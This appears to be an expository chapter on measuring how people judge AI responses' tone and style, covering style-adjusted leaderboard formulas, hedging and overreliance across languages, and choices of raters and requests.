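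Changing a response's tone without changing its facts is hard, especially if an AI model does the rewriting. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five AI models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers. Another AI model judged that between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model that wrote them, sounded either more certain or less certain than the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. Better instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

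At least two people therefore have to compare the versions claim by claim before raters see them, because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues had participants compare pairs of texts for certainty, the participants' agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A well-made set of rewrites gives the strongest evidence about the effect of tone. But it covers only the tones and requests the researcher chose, and real assistants may never write the way the rewrites do. A preference for the warm version of the café feedback doesn't show that people will prefer the warmest AI model.

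### Asking separate questions

Rewriting and expert checks take time, so many studies instead ask raters one question about accuracy and another about tone. This works only if raters keep the two apart. A researcher can test whether they do by changing something that should affect the answer to only one question and checking whether the other answer changes too.

Hosking and colleagues ran such a test by showing raters some responses paired with the wrong request. A description of a toaster is irrelevant to someone who asked about a lamp, but its statements about the toaster can still be true. The instructions told raters to judge whether statements were true regardless of the request, but they still recorded more factual errors in the mismatched responses. Their poor overall opinion of these responses seems to have affected their judgments of the facts.

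Trained raters may be better at separating factual quality from tone. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), ten people with a scientific or technical education compared AI responses written with and without various constraints. They scored four qualities related to information, such as correctness, and two related to presentation, such as readability. The constraints lowered the information scores 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as the presentation scores. For one model, the information scores fell by 16.3% and the presentation scores by 7.0%. If the raters had simply disliked the constrained responses overall, both kinds of score should have fallen about equally. But the constraints may have harmed the presentation too, so we can't tell how much of the 7.0% drop reflects raters' opinion of the information.

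Researchers often look at correlations between the answers instead. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) had people rate 776 conversations with seven AI models. Of the four qualities they rated, naturalness correlated least with overall satisfaction, at 0.626. When the ratings were averaged for each model, even the lowest of these correlations was 0.949. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that raters could not tell the qualities apart, although their ratings of individual conversations varied more independently. Even high correlations between individual ratings would not prove that raters confused the qualities, because a good response may be good in several ways.

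Giving raters the right answer should make the questions easier to separate. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) used an AI judge to assess 480 statistical analyses. The judge was given the correct interpretation of each dataset and reported separately whether an analysis departed from it in its conclusion or only in its tone. Human raters of the café feedback could likewise be told that the plan overestimates the number of customers and leaves out staff costs. They would still have to read carefully, but would not have to find the errors alone.

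### Adjusting scores for style

None of these designs helps someone who already has a million votes from a public website. The usual remedy is to adjust for style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced this adjustment to Chatbot Arena's rankings by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, list items and pieces of bold text.

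For each vote, the method first calculates how much the two answers differ. For length, the formula is

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments in which AI models process text. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give d = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give d = 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. The method then rescales d so that one unit is one standard deviation of the differences across all votes. If z is the rescaled difference, the adjusted model is

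P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

As before, a and b are the scores of the two AI models. γ (gamma) is how much an extra unit of length adds to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. With several features, each has its own γ and z, and the formula adds up their contributions. The leaderboard estimates the scores and the γs together but publishes only the scores, which show how the AI models would be expected to compare if their answers had the same measured style.

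Suppose model A wins 57% of its votes against model B, a log-odds lead of 0.30. Its answers are typically one unit longer, and γ is 0.25. Length therefore accounts for 0.25 of the lead. The remaining 0.05 corresponds to winning 51% of the votes. On the usual leaderboard scale, the lead falls from 52 points to 9.

Researchers can estimate γ because answers vary in length. In this example, A wins 51% of the votes when its answers are as long as B's, and 63% when they are two units longer. If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer, researchers could not tell from votes between A and B whether people preferred A or just preferred longer answers. They would have to estimate γ from votes on other AI models and assume that length matters just as much there.

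In the first version, length mattered far more than the other features. Huang and colleagues later applied the same method to votes in RSI Arena and obtained quite different values, as their comparison shows:

| Feature | γ in Chatbot Arena, 2024 | γ in RSI Arena, first round | γ in RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
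| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A γ of 0.249 means that if two models are otherwise equal, the one whose answer is one unit longer should win 56% of the votes. The RSI Arena estimates come from only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, which helps explain why the estimate for bold text was substantial one week and almost zero the next. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes the effects of these features hard to separate. The estimates therefore shouldn't be read as separate measures of how much people like each feature.

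Other leaderboards adjust for different features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds, which are closer to tone than headings are. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) added the time an answer took to load, and found that people preferred slower answers. Few people enjoy waiting, so loading time is probably a proxy for something else. Scale AI suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also says its statistical model may be missing some other factor. If slower models write better answers, adjusting for loading time penalises them for it. That adjustment alone moved one version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before answering, from second place to seventh.

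### What adjustment did to a French leaderboard

The most detailed study of style adjustment uses votes from the French website Compar:IA. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,293 votes in which people had chosen a winner to score 116 models. They measured formatting, length, and features of the language such as readability and vocabulary variety, which they calculated as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words.

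When all the features were estimated together, an extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. These effects are modest, since a model with one of these advantages would win about 53% or 54% of the votes, respectively, against an otherwise equal model.

The estimate for bold text fell as the researchers added other features to the model, from 27.0% when bold text was the only feature to 19.0% with other formatting included and 11.0% with length and language as well. Vocabulary variety had little to do with length, so its estimate is easier to interpret. But technical terms can also make vocabulary more varied, so an answer with more varied vocabulary may contain more information.

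Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the rankings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

If style had been hiding the models' real ability, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of ability than the raw ranking does. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests and found no evidence of this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models, had a correlation of 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after adjustment for all the features. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven tests, though each change was small enough to be due to chance. The tests are an imperfect check because they cover few of the models whose ranks changed most, and the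 Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3. Many also concentrate on mathematics, science or programming, whereas people use chatbots for a much wider range of tasks.

### Is style a bias or part of what people value?

One argument for removing the effect of style from ratings is that AI companies can use style to win votes. Bold text may impress someone who votes after a quick glance, even if the café's budget doesn't add up, so a company that wants to climb a leaderboard has a reason to train its model to use more of it. In April 2025, LMArena disclosed that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Adjusting for style reduces the benefit of this strategy, at least for the features the leaderboard measures.

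However, good presentation can be part of a good answer. Headings may help the café owner find the section on staff costs, and a longer answer may explain how to work them out. If better models tend to write such answers, style adjustment removes some of their real advantage. In the French data, models that used more formatting also had higher raw scores, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because voters reward formatting for its own sake or because better models format their answers more. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, and both groups of researchers recommend experiments that change the presentation of an answer without changing its content.

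Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained AI models on about 15 million pairs of answers from a question-and-answer website to predict which answer in each pair had received more votes. With more training, the models got better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also got better at recognising correct ones. The models didn't get steadily better at predicting subjective preferences. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the models became less sensitive to style, while the people or AI judges whose preferences they had to predict still favoured certain styles. Being less sensitive to style makes the models more useful for detecting errors, but it also means they miss part of what people like.

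The right view depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a model to summarise contracts may reasonably want to remove the effect of emoji. A researcher who wants to know whether Brazilians and Germans prefer different tones must keep it, because it is part of what the study measures. For that researcher, γ is of more interest than the models' scores.

Even adjusting for length can remove some of the effect of tone. The warm response to the café plan is longer than the blunt one because it includes encouragement. If people like the encouragement, adjusting for length may attribute part of that preference to length and underestimate how much they value warmth. Publishing the raw and adjusted scores together, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, at least shows how much the adjustment changes the results.

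### When groups respond to style differently

Style adjustment usually gives each feature a single γ for all voters, which is a strong assumption for an international leaderboard. Scale AI, for example, uses one set of γs in its model, although 32% of its users are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe.

Suppose two countries supply equal numbers of votes, and model A's answers are always one unit longer than model B's. If the answers were equally long, A would lead by 0.05 in both countries. An extra unit of length adds 0.50 in the first country and nothing in the second, so A's raw leads are 0.55 and 0.05. If a statistician estimates separate model scores for each country but a single length effect γ, it will be about 0.25, halfway between the true values. Subtracting it leaves A ahead by 0.30 in the first country and behind by 0.20 in the second. The countries then appear to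 disagree about which model is better, although they differ only in how much they like long answers.

To test for this, the statistician can let the effect of style vary between groups:

log-odds that A wins in group g = a_g − b_g + (γ + δ_g)z

Here a_g and b_g are the models' scores in group g, and δ_g (delta) is the difference between that group's response to the feature and the overall response, γ. If every δ is close to zero and the estimates are precise, a single γ is good enough for all groups. The scores also need to be free to vary between groups. Otherwise, if one country preferred a long-winded model because it wrote better in the local language, the statistician might conclude that people there liked long answers.

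Compar:IA doesn't record who its voters are, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not compare groups of people. They instead used the same kind of formula to compare conversations with one user message to those with several. In a model that included only formatting, the log-odds effect of bold text was 0.263 after one message. The δ for longer conversations was −0.191, which left an effect of 0.072. The increase in odds from bold text therefore fell from 30.1% to 7.4%. Users decide whether to continue a conversation, so continuing may not be what reduced the effect.

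An overall estimate near zero can hide opposite responses, as in the chatbot experiment in Brazil and Japan. Across all votes, code blocks made no clear difference to an answer's odds of winning. But they were associated with 13.1% higher odds for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests.

Testing many groups requires far more votes than estimating one γ. With four features and ten countries, there are 40 δs, so about two would look statistically significant by chance. A hierarchical model can reduce this problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards the overall γ.

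### When tone carries fact

All these methods assume that a researcher can separate facts from tone. Confidence is the hardest case, because a hedge may be a matter of tone or a statement about the evidence. Belem and colleagues give the example of a radiology report that listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a scan's findings, which an AI model's paraphrase then gave as the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease the patient doesn't have.

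Even careful rewriting to change tone can also change the factual claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers of scientific papers respond to style, and used rules to preserve the content when rewriting text to sound more or less confident. In one example, the confident version says that papers in different styles "invariably differ" in content, while the cautious version says they "tend also to differ". A single pair of papers with different styles and the same content would disprove only the first claim. A rater who prefers the cautious version may therefore prefer it for its accuracy rather than its tone.

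Hedges can also make people misunderstand an answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases. The figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position participants thought the AI had taken, so some of these people had misread it. People moved away more often when the AI expressed low confidence. A cautious tone can accurately convey uncertainty to one reader but leave another unsure which side the answer takes. Speakers of different languages may also read the same hedge differently.

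Other parts of tone can mislead without a false statement. Feedback that praises the café's menu for three paragraphs and mentions the missing staff costs only in the last line is accurate, but the owner may think the omission is minor. "You may want to look at staff costs" is gentler than "You have left out staff costs", but someone who takes "may" literally won't realise that the costs are missing.

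Before collecting ratings, a researcher can therefore write down what readers need to understand from every version and how certain each point is, given the evidence. The café plan definitely leaves out staff costs, so both the warm and the blunt response should make that clear. Whether the café would lose money depends on wages and prices that nobody yet knows, so both should express the same doubt about it. The researcher can then vary the praise, formality and emoji, and ask a few readers what they understood from the response before asking anyone which version they prefer.

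## Measuring trust across languages

A hedge such as "I think" is useful if it leads people to check the answers that need checking, but asking people about their trust can't show whether it does.

### Stated trust, reliance and warranted reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust an assistant, while reliance is trust shown in behaviour. Reliance is warranted if people act on correct answers and doubt wrong ones. Researchers can measure stated trust with a questionnaire alone, but to measure reliance they have to observe people's decisions. To tell whether that reliance is warranted, they must also know which answers were correct.

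How much people say they trust AI often differs from how much they rely on it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it made things up and was bad at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily, partly because nobody else could help them at two in the morning. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people may also rely on an AI to save time or effort, whatever they think of it.

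Reliance is hard to observe outside an experiment. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 AI answers in English-language chats, each with the user's next message. When users were replying to something checkable, they asked the AI to support its answer or disputed it 28.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, users may have relied on the answer, but they may also have checked it elsewhere, which wouldn't appear in the chat records.

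### Why a higher trust rating is not always better

Suppose a new version of the café owner's assistant raises its average trust rating from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5. The increase is good if users had been ignoring sound advice, but bad if they have stopped checking budgets that leave out staff costs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found both problems. People accepted more wrong advice when they reported higher trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 in different tasks), and rejected more correct advice when they reported lower trust (−0.74 to −0.90). The researchers averaged the results at each level of trust, so the link is probably weaker for individuals.

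In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. They gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and let about two thirds of them consult the assistant. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the wrong answers.

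People's confidence in their own answers can be just as misleading. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films and offered them advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. A survey could therefore record a large rise in confidence while people were doing much worse. The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use.

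### Hedges in English

Before anyone compared languages, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how Americans respond to an AI's expressions of certainty. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the beginning of the AI's reply to each, such as "I'm certain it's". The participants chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later. They relied on about 90% of both confident replies and plain ones such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of hedged ones. An assistant that never hedges may therefore seem certain of everything.

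In an interactive version, new participants saw the whole answer and then learned whether they had been right to rely on it. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking up the answer instead. When the AI sounded confident only about correct answers, people learned to follow its wording almost perfectly. With another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, and people relied on wrong confident answers 73% of the time. Although the wording was accurate for the remaining 30 questions, this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. The researchers had excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so ordinary users might do worse.

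Hedges helped in this experiment because they appeared with wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

### How often confident answers are wrong in five languages

Neil Rathi, Dan Jurafsky and Kaitlyn Zhou extended this work to other languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They tested three models released in 2024, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely express certainty or doubt unless told to, so the researchers showed them ten examples, half confident and half uncertain, that used phrases supplied by speakers of each language.

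Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers counted 1–2 as weak, 3–5 as moderate and 6–7 as strong, and used the category that most raters chose. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. These figures are low, considering that the researchers had picked raters whose judgments in a trial were close to their own. Raters mostly disagreed about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, which matters because the study's main measure of overconfidence counts only strong phrases.

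GPT-4o's wording followed the habits linguists have documented in each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, compared with 4% in English. The share of strong phrases was 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, its answer was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model averaged 39% and the smaller one 49%. GPT-4o was also less accurate outside English, so it would probably have made more confident errors there even if it chose its words equally well in every language. It followed the instruction to express certainty or doubt in only 29% of its English responses, but in 77% of its Japanese ones. Rathi and colleagues discarded the responses that didn't follow it, so the error rates for different languages come from different sets of questions.

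Newer models still have the problem, though the evidence comes from other kinds of test. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading open-weight models that give a probability for each possible answer. On average, the models' accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in 13 other languages than in English, but their confidence was only 1.8 points lower. If a company set a minimum confidence level so that the answers it accepted in English were 95% accurate, the answers it accepted in Tamil at the same level would be 90% accurate. The languages did not include Japanese.

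*Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) found the opposite when models judged how difficult texts were and stated their confidence. One Llama model judged 94.7% of French texts and 88.7% of English ones correctly, but stated less confidence in French. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), most models seldom pointed out that a mathematics problem had no solution in English, French or Greek. Two versions of Qwen3 did so more often in Greek than in English. The direction of the language gap seems to depend on the task, the model and whether researchers measure the model's probabilities or its words. None of these tests examined whether people relied on the answers.

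Translation can also change the apparent gap. Du and colleagues had models answer the same questions in two translations, one by a person and one by an AI. The models did better on the AI translation in all 23 comparisons. A study that uses AI translations may therefore make models look more reliable outside English than they are.

### How the same people read two languages

Rathi and colleagues tested how readers respond by recruiting 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each person answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the earlier American experiment, participants saw only the beginning of the AI's reply and chose whether to use its answer or look it up themselves.

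Comparing the same people in both languages removes many differences between groups. If Japanese speakers are more willing than French speakers to rely on AI in general, this should affect their choices in English too. When the researchers compared each person's choices in the two languages, French speakers treated French phrases much as they treated English ones, even though people relied on 55% of strong phrases in French and the English average for all three groups was 66%.

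Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase was weak, moderate or strong. A Japanese hedge was therefore less likely to make them look up the answer. The study's main result is that models hedged more in Japanese, but readers took less notice of the hedges.

But the Japanese hedges may have been milder. The most common were versions of "I think it is X", while the English ones were mostly "it could be X" or "it might be X". Japanese raters classed "I think" as weak, but French and German raters classed the equivalent phrases as moderate. Readers may have relied on "I think" because it expresses less doubt than "it might be". To separate these explanations, a researcher could show readers each phrase and ask how likely they think the answer is to be correct, as well as whether they would check it.

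Experience in one language can also affect behaviour in another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, had people write charity advertisements with an AI assistant in English and Spanish. Those who used the Spanish assistant first used the English one less afterwards. Rathi and colleagues randomised the order of the languages, which should prevent the order from consistently favouring one language. But their participants spoke excellent English, and people who speak only Japanese may read Japanese hedges differently.

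### Answers that are wrong and relied on

The share of all answers that are both wrong and relied on is a more useful measure than the error rate or the reliance rate alone, because it shows how often people act on bad answers. If 15% of an assistant's confident answers are wrong, and people rely on 90% of both the right and the wrong ones, then 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of the confident answers are wrong and relied on. If people noticed some of the errors and relied on only 60% of the wrong answers, the share would fall to 9%.

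Rathi and colleagues calculated this share for answers with strong phrases. The figures for GPT-4o were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong phrases that came with a wrong answer | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strong phrases that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Wrong and relied on | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The share is more than one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. Most of this difference comes from GPT-4o's error rate, which was about a third higher in Japanese, while reliance was about a fifth higher. The calculation combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and people may not rely on AI equally for both. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rel-A.I.* that people relied on AI 10% more for questions that involved calculation.

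The figures leave out hedged answers, which were much more common in Japanese. To include them, a researcher would calculate the share for each kind of wording and add the results. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong in both of two languages, however the assistant words them. In the first language, 80 of 100 answers are confident and 20 are hedged, and people rely on 80% of the confident ones and 20% of the hedged ones. The number of answers that are wrong and relied on is

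80 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 13.6

In the second language, 40 answers are confident and 60 are hedged. If people respond to the wording in the same way, the number falls to 8.8. But if they rely on 60% of the hedged answers, it is

40 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 13.6

The extra hedging then achieves nothing. This may happen in Japanese, but the published figures for strong phrases can't show whether readers' response cancels all or only part of the benefit.

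Trust ratings can hide large differences in this measure. In the following invented example, two language groups give an assistant the same rating, and each group relies on 70 of the assistant's 100 answers.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correct and relied on | 66 | 56 |
| Correct but doubted | 14 | 24 |
| Wrong but relied on | 4 | 14 |
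| Wrong and doubted | 16 | 6 |

Speakers of language A are good at telling which answers to doubt. Speakers of language B rely on 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so they can't tell them apart. Wrong answers that speakers rely on make up 4% of all answers in language A and 14% in language B.

A low share isn't enough to make an assistant useful, because the share would be zero if people ignored every answer. A study should also report how many correct answers people doubted. The points system from the American experiment combines the two measures and gives 62 points in language A and 42 in language B. If the penalty for a wrong answer about medicine were five points instead of one, the totals would be 46 and −14. Someone has to decide how serious each mistake is, and should do so before seeing the results.

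### Which kinds of trust can be compared between groups

Researchers can score warranted reliance because they have evidence about whether each answer is correct. A fair comparison between languages needs questions of equal difficulty and participants who know similarly little about the subject. Someone who already knows the capital of Malawi may agree with the AI without relying on it. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed dealt with this by having people decide in more than one step. If people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, a researcher can see whether the advice changed their minds. Answers should also be about equally easy to check in each language, since people may have good reason to rely on AI more if their language has few other sources.

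Some stated trust can be scored too. If people estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, a researcher can compare their estimates with the results. About 80% of the answers someone gives an 80% chance should be correct. Responses to general questions such as "Do you trust this assistant?" can't be checked this way. In *CompanionSim* (2026), ratings of chatbots, including trust, started at quite different levels in four countries, although people reacted similarly when a chatbot behaved like a companion. Those ratings don't show which country's level of trust was right.

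Behaviour can also express a preference. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese participants kept slightly more of an AI's draft when it was written in the less explicit style associated with Japanese communication. The researchers called this reliance, but neither style was the correct one, so keeping more of a draft mainly shows that people liked it. The game described earlier, in which people chose how many points to send to a chatbot, also had no answers to check.

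Warmth seems to be mostly a matter of preference, at least in small amounts. In *Rel-A.I.*, greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of an AI's warmth by 33% but reliance by less than 2%. But expressions of doubt can change whether people check an answer, and people's preferences are a poor guide to how much doubt an assistant should express. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that, in datasets of human preferences that developers use to train AI models, people chose hedged texts less often than confident or plain ones. A developer who followed those preferences would remove hedges even from answers that needed them. It would be better to test which Japanese phrases lead readers to check doubtful answers, and then let Japanese speakers choose the most natural among those that work.

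## Choosing the raters, the tasks and the responses they compare

A researcher who wants Japanese speakers to choose the most natural hedge first has to decide which speakers to ask, which requests to show them and which hedges to offer. Each decision can change the result.

### Who does the rating

Public voting sites let anyone ask whatever they like and vote on the responses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's voters as a large and changing public, so a model's spring and autumn scores may come from different kinds of people. Voters aren't paid, so they probably ask about things that interest them. But people who enjoy comparing AI models may not want the same things from an assistant as a café owner who only wants her budget checked.

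The French site Compar:IA had attracted more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. According to *compar:IA*, schools and universities use it widely, and a national course in digital skills should bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. If the site's votes favour patient explanations, this may reflect the number of students rather than French taste. The developers leave about 5% of conversations out of the published data because an AI model has detected personal information in them. The omitted conversations probably include some of the requests for personal advice in which tone matters most.

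A paid panel gives the researcher more control over who the raters are. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers filled 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, so small groups had enough raters to study. But everyone in such a panel has chosen to do paid tasks online.

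The PRISM conversations, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, came from far more countries. But only the British and American samples, 473 of the 1,500 people, were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. That left at most 1,027 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 14 each. In addition, 99% of the comparisons were in English. The data are enough to show that people around the world disagree, but not to describe what people in most of these countries prefer.

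*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used both national samples and a paid panel. For a survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. For a larger dataset called Community Alignment, the researchers hired 3,603 people in the same countries through a data-labelling company. They wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but had trouble recruiting them. In India, 69% of the raters were men, 4% were 55 or older and 82% had completed some form of post-secondary education. Older people in several countries struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Raters had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English, so people who spoke no English could not take part.

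Language requirements also exclude people. Outside India, the raters had to be native speakers of their country's main language. This makes raters less likely to dislike a response because they misread it, but it leaves out immigrants who use an assistant in their second language and may prefer plainer wording and fewer jokes. Indian raters worked in either Hindi or English, although about a quarter of them were Dravidian, a group whose languages include Tamil and Telugu.

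A sample that matches the national population in age and education can still miss people with no internet access. A retired farmer who answers online surveys may have different tastes from one of the same age and education who has never been online. Suppose a fifth of adults in a country are offline, and 60% of the rest prefer the warm response when shown responses to the café plan. The national share is 48% if nobody offline prefers it and 68% if everyone offline does. Post-stratification, which reweights groups to match a population, can't narrow this range because the sample has no offline raters to reweight.

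Whether the gap matters depends on whose preferences the score should represent. A company that wants to please its current customers can ignore people who are offline, but a government that plans to put an assistant in every post office should interview some of those people in person.

### The same requests or local ones

Researchers can give every country the same requests or let people in each country write their own. Shared requests make comparisons fairer, but some don't suit every country. The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* left out a few requests in some countries, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. People also had to judge answers to questions they hadn't asked, and someone who isn't grieving may judge a condolence message differently from someone who is.

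*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 questions that draw on Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture. Native speakers studying abroad searched social media for posts about culture shock to find customs that local people take for granted. Native speakers then ranked AI models' answers and scored them from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the culture.

Questions like these can reveal problems that a translated American list would miss, but the scores are hard to compare between cultures. Google's Gemma2-9B model, for example, averaged 6.5 out of 10 on a test with Chinese questions and 5.1 on one with Japanese questions. The model may know less about Japan, or the Japanese questions may have been harder or scored more strictly.

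Guo and colleagues also relied on very few raters. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people did most of the rating, and nine others rated a sample of the same answers. The two groups agreed closely, at 0.84 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring for judging whether an answer gets a custom right, which most people in a culture may know. It's less useful for judging tone, because a few people with similar backgrounds can agree about what they like while most of their compatriots like something else.

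PRISM's participants also wrote their own requests, and only one person rated the answers to each request. If a Brazilian preferred a warm answer and a German preferred a blunt one, the reason could be their different tastes or their different requests.

As the earlier example of personal and business requests showed, two countries with identical tastes can get different scores because they ask for different things. A different mix of tasks can even reverse a real difference:

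| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the warm response to a personal request | 75% | 70% |
| Prefer the warm response to a business request | 45% | 40% |
| Share of requests that are personal | 20% | 80% |
| Prefer the warm response overall | 51% | 64% |

Warmth is more popular in country A than in country B for both personal requests (75% against 70%) and business requests (45% against 40%). But 80% of country A's requests are about business, compared with 20% of country B's, and warmth is less popular for business requests in both countries. Country A's overall figure is therefore 0.20 × 75 + 0.80 × 45 = 51%, while country B's is 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 40 = 64%. If the researcher gives personal and business requests equal weight in both countries, the figures become 60% and 55%, which correctly puts country A ahead.

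Equal weights are right for comparing tastes, but each country's own mix of tasks is better for measuring how satisfied people are with a product, because it reflects what they use the product for. The mix may itself be a cultural difference, if people in country B are more willing to discuss their problems with a machine. Reweighting also depends on how well the categories group similar requests. For example, a bereavement and a quarrel with a flatmate are both personal, but they call for different tones.

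Whitehouse and colleagues combined the two approaches. They wrote request templates in English with blanks for details such as the country or a holiday, and native speakers translated the templates and filled in the blanks. One template is a request for advice on how to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. The task is the same everywhere, but a good answer depends on local manners.

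In Community Alignment, raters first compared responses to shared requests that professional translators had put into their language, then wrote requests of their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so a researcher can see how much people disagree when judging the same request.

### Why the responses have to differ

People can choose only among the responses they are shown. If every response to the café plan is warm, the votes may show which warm response people like best, but they can't show whether people would have preferred a blunt one.

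If the two responses in every comparison are equally blunt, we can't tell from the votes whether raters like or dislike bluntness, however many votes we collect. The difference in bluntness, z, is always zero, so the term γz in the style-adjustment formula is zero whatever value γ raters place on bluntness.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested whether AI models' responses differ enough to reveal people's values. The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests, such as ones for travel tips or help with writing. Each of the 15,000 survey participants saw 20 of these requests and chose among four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

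Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, care for the environment and a say in decisions. A choice scored 1 if the response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices.

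In all five countries, the typical person scored near the middle of both dimensions, but many people scored well to either side. The distributions looked similar across countries. The dimensions distinguish countries well when people answer questions about God or abortion, but they did not for these everyday requests.

The researchers then gave the requests to 21 AI models and used GPT-4o to compare each model's responses with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were secular-rational and self-expressive. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

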